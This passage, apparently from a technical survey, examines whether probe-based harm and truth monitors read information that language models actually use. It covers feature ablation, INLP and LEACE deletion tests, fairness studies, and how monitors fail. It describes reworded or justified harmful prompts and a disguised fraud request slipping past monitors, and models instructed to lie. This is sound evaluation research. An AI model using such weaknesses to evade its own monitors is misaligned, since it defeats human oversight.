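A probe can also be partly causal, like the $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ probe in the addition network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a probe in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers gave the model factual statements, asked it to label each one "True" or "False", and instructed it to give the wrong answer. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

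To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned features:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input, which is usually zero. The probe's score is roughly $\sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. Tiwari's team ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in $f_i$. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This small overlap is still far above chance, which would give fewer than one match in the top 100.

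The team then deleted groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Deleting features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting an equal number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so general breakdown does not explain the flips.

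The probe's direction still affects the model's answers. Deleting the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, more than deleting the 16 shared features did. Deleting the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score flipped 17.6%. Ranking features by weight alone was misleading because it ignores how often and how strongly each feature is active. Ranking by the model's sensitivity alone was no better, since deleting the top 16 features flipped only 5.4%.

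In one test, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, so the deletion pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder, which reconstructed the activations imperfectly. On a held-out split, the gap between feature types narrowed, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

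A list of the probe's largest weights can mislead someone auditing a monitor, because the model may not use the features with those weights. The auditor has to intervene on those features to find out whether they affect the model's behavior as well as the probe's score.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Harm is an especially difficult concept to test for causal use because safety training ties it closely to refusal. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups might be detecting the model's representation of harm, its decision to refuse, or a mix of both.

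Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal using the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed formatting tokens that come before the model's reply. Activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other answered requests just before the reply. The difference-of-means directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2.

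Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the directions apart. After a request, such as one for a cake recipe, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

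The first half of this result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The second half is less clear. In the comments on a forum post of the same title, the researchers explain that they measured refusal in this test as the rate of answering "No", and that the refusal direction may act by promoting refusal-like words. If so, it would keep the answer at "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed.

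*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in one multilingual model. The signal distinguishing harmful from harmless requests was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18. The two directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. Refusal could still depend on the harm signal, because an MLP can read one direction and write its result along a perpendicular one.

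In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used interchange interventions to find out what refusal depends on, copying progressively larger parts of the model's moral representations from one request to a matched one. In OLMo-3, copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying the whole three-dimensional moral subspace, but moral judgments kept responding as more was copied. About three-quarters of the information behind refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

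Deleting the refusal direction from the same model cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, but moral judgments barely changed and a linear probe could still read moral content with 100% accuracy. A developer who checked only that probe would not have noticed that the model had stopped refusing requests. The interchange result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model and may not generalize. In Llama, refusal seemed to draw on broad moral content.

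### Monitors compared with the model's own refusals

Zhao's team used the harmfulness signal at the end of the request to build a monitor, Latent Guard, to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, put this idea through a harder test. They compared 38 activation-based monitors with the refusals of 15 language models. To make the comparison fair, they set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. On held-out prompts similar to the training data, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. They then used 2,248 prompts whose wording pointed the wrong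 way, including harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. These are the median results across the models:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
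| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

The linear probe and the two text classifiers above Llama Guard 3 in the table were trained on 2,000 examples per class, and Latent Guard on 100. More data hardly improved Latent Guard at the end of the request.

The best monitor in the table reads the activations just before the reply, where the decision to refuse should be visible. To measure how closely a monitor follows that decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, $A$ and $B$, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s monitor ranks the prompts $A$ refused above those it answered. Their measure is

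$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the monitors responded only to the prompt, both would give each prompt the same score. Since $A$ refused exactly the prompts that $B$ answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for $A$ would then mean 0.3 for $B$, and $\Pi_{AB}$ would be 0. $\Pi_{AB}$ is positive when each monitor's scores follow its own model's decisions. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard had a $\Pi_{AB}$ of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that a model would begin its reply with a refusal, a direct readout of the decision, had a $\Pi_{AB}$ of 0.45.

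On the reworded prompts, every monitor that beat the model's refusals had a value of at least 0.25. Monitors with values up to 0.18 had a median gain of at most 3 points, and no monitor had a value between 0.18 and 0.25. Training the linear probe just before the reply on more harm labels also made it worse. Its gain over the model's refusals fell from 8 points with 100 examples per class to minus 2.5 points with 2,000, as the probe moved away from the decision.

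Part of the successful monitors' advantage came from the way the study counted refusals. It searched replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and missed refusals that were worded differently. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Latent Guard's gain just before the reply, 7 points in the median model, therefore overstates how much it adds to the model's own refusals.

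The one exception came when the threshold was set on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. But at that threshold, the probe at the end of the request also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), while the models refused only 4% of them. The study tested only simple monitors at two token positions, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so a monitor that combined information from the whole prompt might do better.

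The signal just before the reply is closely tied to what the model does, as a guarantee would require, but for the same reason it tends to fail when the model does. When a fraud request posing as fraud prevention got past Gemma-3-12B, Latent Guard missed it both there and at the end of the request. The signal at the end of the request is a more independent check, but it was no better than a text classifier that doesn't use the model's activations.

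### When prediction is enough

A developer might reply that a detector only has to predict. A barometer helps forecast storms even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a probe can flag dangerous requests whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

A monitor can be useful without proof that the model uses the information it detects, as long as the target is a property of the request and the monitor faces the kind of traffic on which the operator tested it. For example, a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whatever the model does with it. The misuse probes for Gemini are useful under these conditions, even if nobody shows that Gemini's decisions depend on the information the probes detect.

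A monitor can even benefit from reading information that the model fails to act on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared refusals in 23 languages. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harmfulness direction fitted on the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. Deleting that direction sharply reduced refusals in the widely used languages, so the models used it there. In the other languages, harmful requests scored lower along the direction, and many seem to have fallen short of the level that triggers a refusal.

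A monitor could catch many of those requests, but its operator would need to move the threshold, because the scores shift for the monitor as well. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples per class in the new language often improved the threshold. They also used a calibrated classifier to decide when to add or delete the harmfulness direction during generation. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5.

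The reply is weaker when the inputs change. Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict a Spanish noun's grammatical gender from the activations for the whole sentence. The probes were over 90% accurate on natural text, but accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above chance, when the researchers added sentences with the gender switched and the rest of the meaning unchanged. Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts had a similar effect on harm monitors, lowering the AUROC of the linear probe at the end of the request from at least 0.998 to 0.81. An attacker will look for inputs like these, where the monitor's score no longer tracks the model's behaviour. But if the behaviour depends on the quantity the monitor reads, and the model has no other way to produce that behaviour, lowering the score tends to prevent it too.

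The reply also assumes that the model stays the same, but companies keep updating the models they deploy. In the addition network, further training could scramble $u_1$ without causing a single wrong answer, so training would have no reason to preserve it. A monitor that read $u_1$ would then fail, and the network's accuracy would not reveal the failure. Damage to $u_2$ would immediately cause wrong sums. Training therefore tends to preserve information that a model uses, although it can still move that information to a different direction.

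Reblitz-Richardson measured such a move. The first stage of fine-tuning rotated OLMo-3's moral subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with its original orientation, even though moral content remained perfectly readable. A new probe would work as well as before, but an old one would not. Suppose that a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the harmful mean 3 standard deviations above the harmless one, and that the operator sets the threshold for 1% false alarms. If the harm direction rotates by the same amount and nothing else changes, the old probe sees a gap of only $3 \times 0.757 = 2.27$ standard deviations:

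| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold | 25% | 52% |

The AUROC hardly moves, but the miss rate doubles. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this kind of failure. How serious it is depends on the update. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. An operator can find out how serious the failure is only by retesting the monitor on labelled examples, at the threshold in use, each time the model changes.

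## Redundant copies and how to test whether a direction is needed

Deleting a probe's direction from a model's activations often doesn't remove the information that the probe reads. Researchers often use this deletion to test whether the model needs that information. They let the model finish its run, then conclude that it needed the information if the behaviour disappears and didn't need it if nothing changes. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information.

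### Deleting one direction

Let $w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

The old probe now gives every activation the same score. The remaining layers process $h'$, and the researcher compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour in a normal run.

A refit test checks whether deleting a direction removed the information. The researcher fits a new probe to the edited activations and tests it on held-out examples. If the new probe does as well as the old one did before the deletion, the deletion disabled the old probe but left the information in place. This happens when a model stores a concept in two coordinates and the researcher deletes only one.

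A concept can stay readable after its probe's direction is deleted, even without a second copy. Take the activation $(a, a+z)$ from the LEACE example, where $z$ is the concept, $a$ is something unrelated, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The best probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second and reads $z$ perfectly. Deleting its direction, $(-1, 1)$, leaves only the sum of the coordinates, $2a + z$. This sum is 3 or $-1$ when $z$ is $+1$, and 1 or $-3$ when $z$ is $-1$, so a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.75.

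Deleting the direction $(0, 1)$, which is the difference between the class means, would have left only $a$, and no probe could then beat guessing. By the LEACE theorem, deleting a single direction defeats every linear probe of a two-class concept only if it is the direction in which the class means differ. A probe trained for accuracy usually has a different direction, because it also uses some coordinates to cancel noise in others.

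### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues' *Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deletes one probe's direction after another until new linear probes do no better than chance. The deleted directions span a subspace, which a researcher can delete while the model runs to see whether the model can still do its task.

In the example above, the second probe reads the sum of the coordinates. Deleting its direction, $(1, 1)$, leaves nothing, so INLP has removed $a$ along with $z$. The number of directions INLP removes is therefore a poor estimate of how many copies a model holds. In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single deletion along the difference between class means. The single deletion protected against linear probes about as well and changed the rest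 of the space less.

### What Jiang found in small sequence models

Jiang applied the refit test and INLP to models trained on three main tasks, each of which requires keeping track of something while reading a sequence. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the second task, it combines a series of rearrangements of three objects and outputs the result. In the third, it reads a string of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, with four training runs per combination. These included transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running state from token to token.

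Deleting the probe's direction almost never removed the information. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, a refitted probe had the same accuracy as the original, 1.000. In the last layer of the Parity Mamba, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across all 60 runs, 58 of the refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. The deletion's effect on task accuracy was misleading. On the bracket task, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy even though the information was still there. On the other two tasks they lost at most 4.9%, but this doesn't show that they didn't need the information, because the deletion rarely removed it.

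The results with INLP were very different. Jiang measured the damage as a relative drop, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears. For a model with 99% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%, a relative drop of 0.89 lowers accuracy to about 55%. On Parity and the rearrangement task, deleting the INLP subspace caused relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting a random subspace of the same size caused drops of at most 0.039.

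The experiment also covered two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Here INLP could delete up to 256 of 768 dimensions:

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | Refitted probe after | Relative drop | Drop for random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Parity | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba, Parity | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
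| Pythia, brackets | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba, brackets | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance accuracy (50% on Parity and about 9% on brackets), so the erasure was incomplete. On Parity, the models clearly depended on the deleted subspace, and no single probe direction contained everything they could use. The bracket result for Pythia is weaker evidence, because deleting 256 random directions was also very damaging.

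The Parity result is less surprising than it looks because the probe's target was the model's own answer, and in most of the small networks the deletion was in the last layer, followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. Removing all linear information about the answer there should ruin the output. The small bracket transformer provides better evidence because the deletion was in the first of its four layers. Removing 32 directions there caused a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. A harm monitor usually reads a property of the request from a middle layer, so neither result shows that a model's harmful behaviour depends on what the monitor reads.

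By contrast, in one run, a small Mamba trained on Parity still solved the task after INLP removed 23 directions and brought a refitted probe down to 51.4%. The model may have used a nonlinear trace, or the refitted probe may have missed something. This result in a harm monitor should worry a developer, because the behaviour would have continued without anything a linear probe could find.

Jiang also found that deleting a single direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the concept was most readable. In Mamba on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, where the deletion lowered task performance by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 46 points four layers earlier. A developer who places a monitor where its accuracy is highest may be choosing a layer where the model depends little on that one direction.

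### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can remove too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these failures of completeness and selectivity. A complete intervention fully removes or changes the target property, and a selective one leaves other properties alone.

They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. For a property with two values, suppose that a validation probe assigns probability $p$ to one of them after an attempted removal. The completeness of the removal is

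$$c = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert$$

Completeness is 0.2 if the probe still assigns 90% probability to the value, and 1 if it assigns equal probability to each value. Selectivity, also scored from 0 to 1, measures how little a validation probe's predictions for another property change.

Canby and colleagues tested interventions on BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, with the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", as the non-target property. In the last layer, at its best setting, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes each activation towards the opposite value instead of deleting the information, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Changing a property therefore seems to work better than removing it.

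The comparison may be unfair to removal. The validation probes were trained only on natural activations, and no natural sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so their predictions after a removal are hard to interpret. Canby's team raise this possibility, but they see it as a problem with the idea of removing a property. A fixed validation probe can also make an intervention look more complete than it is, because an edit may make that probe fail when a newly trained one could still recover the property. The refit test avoids this by training a new probe on the edited activations.

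Selectivity matters a good deal for the amnesic probing experiments on BERT, in which INLP deleted nearly all of the activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of them. Besides INLP, they used LEACE and mean projection, which deletes one direction per class, found from the class means. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.1% before any deletion:

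| Property | INLP | Random, same size | Mean projection | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its results don't show whether BERT uses them. Mean projection deleted 41 and 45 directions, compared with INLP's 779 and 765, and did much more damage than its random control. LEACE gave similar results. These results are better evidence than the original experiment that BERT uses grammatical relations, although the deletions may also have removed correlated properties.

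Requiring a perfect score on the refit test can lead researchers to delete too much. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One coordinate encodes number and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number coordinate is the right intervention, but a new probe can still recover number from the verb coordinate unless the researcher deletes that too. In a harm monitor, topic could play the same part as the verb, so a successful refit may be detecting a correlate of harm rather than a second copy of it.

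To break the correlation between the concept part of an activation and the rest, they pair the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another. They then measure how much information about the concept each part contains. By this measure, a single direction found by LEACE held a large share of the information about verb number. In two language models, changing that direction could also control the number of the verb produced. It did not work for grammatical gender in French.

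### Interventions that work through an unused pathway

An intervention can also change the output even though the model doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \cdot u_1 + 2 \cdot u_2 + 1 \cdot u_3$$

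The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose that a researcher runs the network on 1, and replaces the activation's component along $(1, 1, 0)$ with its value from a run on 5:

| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $u_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
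| $u_3$ | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The variation in the first unit activates the second, which is otherwise inactive. The output then changes exactly as if the researcher had swapped the third unit, even though the intervention never touched it.

They found something similar in GPT-2. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, in which John then gives something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient. Swapping a direction inside one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

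Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct explanation. In the copying network, raising $u_3$ by 2 and lowering $u_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction has a part that cannot affect the output. Removing that part and swapping what is left gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the unit that carries the signal would look like an illusion by this check. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the job, so a large partial shift from one of them still matters.

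The objection weakens the check, but a changed output still doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction. No input to the copying network can produce the swapped activation $(3, 2, 1)$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common types of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also switch on computations that are normally inactive.

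Monitors usually read the residual stream, where the problem seems less severe. Swapping the value along a direction that Makelov and colleagues found there changed GPT-2's answer in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have written for a token, so no other path at that token can carry a signal that competes with the swap.

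### Necessity checks on safety probes

A developer can use a monitor's direction to detect a behaviour, add it to the activations to steer the model, or delete it to see whether the behaviour stops. Deleting a direction may not stop the behaviour, even if the direction works well for detection and steering. Jayabahu (2026) ran this deletion test on a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gave the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

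Deleting the probe's direction left the model's answers unchanged, but a refitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu had decided before the experiment to count the deletion as successful only if that score was 0.600 or less. INLP was also inconclusive. At one layer, deleting two or four directions brought the score just under 0.600, but probes fitted to shuffled labels could reach about 0.58 by chance, and deleting eight directions raised the score to 0.608. At an earlier layer, the score never fell below 0.91. Jayabahu calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative". Swapping the whole activation did flip the answers, so the model was using something in that activation.

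Deleting two directions left an AUROC of 0.727 when the dataset had fewer examples than the activation's 3,584 coordinates, and 0.600 when it had 4,000 examples. A probe fitted to too few examples partly memorises them, so deleting its direction removes less of the concept.

Steering was a poor substitute. Jayabahu compared a direction fitted only on conversations with allies with one fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals. The second was the better truth detector. But in a model instructed to lie to rivals, when the secret bit was 1, reversing the sign of a moderate push changed the rate of truthful answers by 45 percentage points with the first direction and by 12.5 with the second.

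Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found an even clearer case of information surviving deletion. They gave four language models the same maths problems in 11 languages, estimated a subspace that captured differences between languages, and deleted it. In three of the models, the accuracy of a probe fitted before the deletion fell to between 24% and 36%. Probes refitted after the deletion stayed above 99.7% in all four. An operator who saw only the old probe's results might have concluded that the deletion had removed the language information.

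This is strong evidence that the subspace didn't contain all the information, but it doesn't show that the models use what remained, because the edits in this test didn't pass through later layers. The subspace was also estimated on one set of problems and tested on another, so some of the surviving information may reflect differences between the two sets. An edit can change behaviour considerably without erasing the information it targets. In a separate test, partly suppressing the subspace while Qwen2.5 wrote its answers raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%.

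Deleting one direction can still produce useful evidence. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction associated with "derailing", a response pattern it studies, at all 80 layers of a language model so that later layers could not write it back. The behaviour fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The model evidently uses something along the deleted direction, but some responses still derailed, so the behaviour can also occur without it.

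### A test for a monitor's direction

A developer could combine these checks in five steps:

1. Fit the probe on more examples than the activation has coordinates, and record how often the model refuses and how often it produces harmful output.
2. Delete the probe's direction at the monitored layer and every later one, and run the model again. Repeat with random directions that carry a similar amount of variation.
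3. Refit linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, and compare them with probes fitted to shuffled labels. Check each topic separately, in case the new probes are reading topic.
4. If a refitted probe succeeds, delete more. Start with LEACE, which removes the least, and use INLP if linear probes still succeed on new data. Compare each deletion with a random subspace of the same size.
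5. Check that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks.

The result depends on both the behaviour and the refitted probes:

| Harmful behaviour after deletion | Refitted probes | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more than with random deletion | At chance | The behaviour depends on something in the deleted directions, either the concept or a correlate. |
| Falls more than with random deletion | Succeed | The model uses the deleted directions, but information about the concept remains elsewhere, and the model might come to use it. |
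| Unchanged | Succeed | Inconclusive, because the model may be using the information that remains. |
| Unchanged or more frequent | At chance | The behaviour can occur without any information that the probes can find at this layer. |

The two kinds of behaviour in step 1 need separate counts because they can move in opposite directions. In the multilingual experiments described earlier, deleting a harmfulness direction sharply reduced refusals, which shows that refusing depended on that direction. But if the model then writes the attack code, the result counts against the monitor, because an attacker who finds a prompt with the same effect would disable both the refusal and the alarm.

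## Fairness research: encoding a protected attribute and relying on it

A deletion test on a finished model is hard to interpret if some of the information survives. Fairness researchers have run a more direct experiment. They train many versions of a model, varying how strongly each one encodes a protected attribute such as age, sex or race, and measure whether the decisions change too. If readability and use went together, the versions in which the attribute is easiest to read would also rely on it most.

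### Shortcut testing on chest X-rays

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) examined whether models that diagnose disease from medical images use age as a shortcut. They define a shortcut as a use of the attribute that adds little accuracy but makes the model less fair. Their main example was a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays.

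They first froze a trained diagnostic network and fitted a linear probe for age to its second-to-last layer. The probe was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for every patient and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age. The diagnostic network therefore encoded age weakly, even though it hadn't been trained to predict age.

To vary the encoding, the team added a second output head that predicts age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. Training then changes the shared layers in proportion to

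$$-\left(\nabla L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\, \nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

where each $L$ is the error of one head and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, the direction of change that would increase that error fastest. A positive $\lambda$ makes age easier to read from the shared features, a negative one makes it harder, and zero gives the ordinary diagnostic model. With 25 values of $\lambda$ and five training runs for each, they had 125 models, and they fitted a new linear age probe to every one.

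The study measured unfairness by how much a model's error rates depend on the patient's age. One logistic curve describes how the chance of detecting a real effusion changes with age, and another does the same for false alarms. The average steepness of the two curves, ignoring sign, is called $s$. Over $\Delta$ years, the disparity is a factor of $e^{s\Delta}$ in the odds of a detection or false alarm, so an $s$ of 0.01 corresponds to a disparity of 10.5% per decade of life.

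Making age easier to read than in the ordinary model barely changed how well the models detected effusion. Making it harder to read seemed to improve fairness slightly, but at the cost of worse detection. The team then resampled the X-rays to make age more or less informative about the disease, and repeated the experiment:

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the age probe's error and unfairness |
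|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | $-0.224$ |
| Biased | 11.2 years | $-0.668$ |
| Balanced | Close to zero | Not significant |

The correlations are negative because a larger probe error means weaker encoding. With biased data, models that encoded age more strongly were clearly less fair, and a negative $\lambda$ could roughly halve the unfairness with a slight loss of accuracy. With balanced data, the strength of the encoding made no systematic difference.

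For a monitor, the most useful comparison is between models in which age was about equally readable. Brown and colleagues compared all the models whose age probe had an error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of about 1.6% per decade, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data. Someone who knew only the probe's accuracy could not have told the two groups apart.

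The two kinds of model probably encoded age for different reasons. With biased data, even an ordinary model had an age error of 9.2 years, because age helped it predict the disease. With the original data, an ordinary model's error was about 12 years, so the balanced models with errors near 9 most likely encoded age because training with the age head rewarded it. If so, training made age more readable without making the diagnosis depend on it. Rewarding a language model for making harm readable could have the same result.

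In the original data, models that encoded age more strongly were fairer, not less fair, at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones.

### Race, heart size and acne

In a second collection of X-rays, the team varied how strongly models encoded whether a patient was Black or White while the models learned to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The correlation between encoding strength and unfairness was 0.469. It is positive because here the team measured encoding by the AUROC of a race probe, which rises as the encoding gets stronger. Some of the models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so the ordinary model's use of race was a shortcut.

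Changing how strongly the skin models encoded age did not systematically change their fairness, although acne had looked like an even clearer case of a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, and an age probe on the skin model had an error of 9.6 years, against 13.3 for a model with no information. The model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and its $s$ of 0.058 to 0.076 was higher than the average of 0.038 in the biased X-ray models. Brown and colleagues suggest that the lower sensitivity may have other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or the labels being less reliable for them.

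The acne result doesn't rule out a weak dependence on age. The correlation was $-0.177$ (p = 0.07), not much weaker than the $-0.224$ that counted as significant for effusion. The method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not estimate its size.

### Internal bias and application bias

Fairness researchers in language technology had often assumed that biased representations lead to biased decisions. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) supports part of this reasoning by proving that, on balanced data, a classifier that leaks nothing about the protected attribute satisfies three standard definitions of fairness, though it adds that zero leakage is hard to achieve. The proof doesn't show that leakage makes a classifier unfair.

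Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Their internal measure, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks whether the vectors for male words lie closer to those for words about careers or science, and the vectors for female words closer to those for words about family or art. They made word vectors less biased or deliberately more biased, then used them to work out which person a pronoun refers to and to detect hate speech. For each task, they measured differences in precision and recall between groups.

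No relationship between internal bias and application bias held across tasks, languages and types of word vector. In the pronoun task, the two were moderately correlated for word2vec vectors but not for vectors from fastText, which builds words from fragments. In English hate-speech detection, internal bias correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers had edited finished vectors, and negatively when they had changed the training text.

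Later studies had mixed results. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports that, across 19 language models, bias measured inside the model did not reliably correlate with bias measured in applications, even after correcting for mismatches between the measures. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a small language model's input vectors also changed its bias in use. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the earlier comparisons often measured one bias internally and a different one in the application. When they matched the words used in the two measurements, some correlations became moderate or high, while others stayed near zero.

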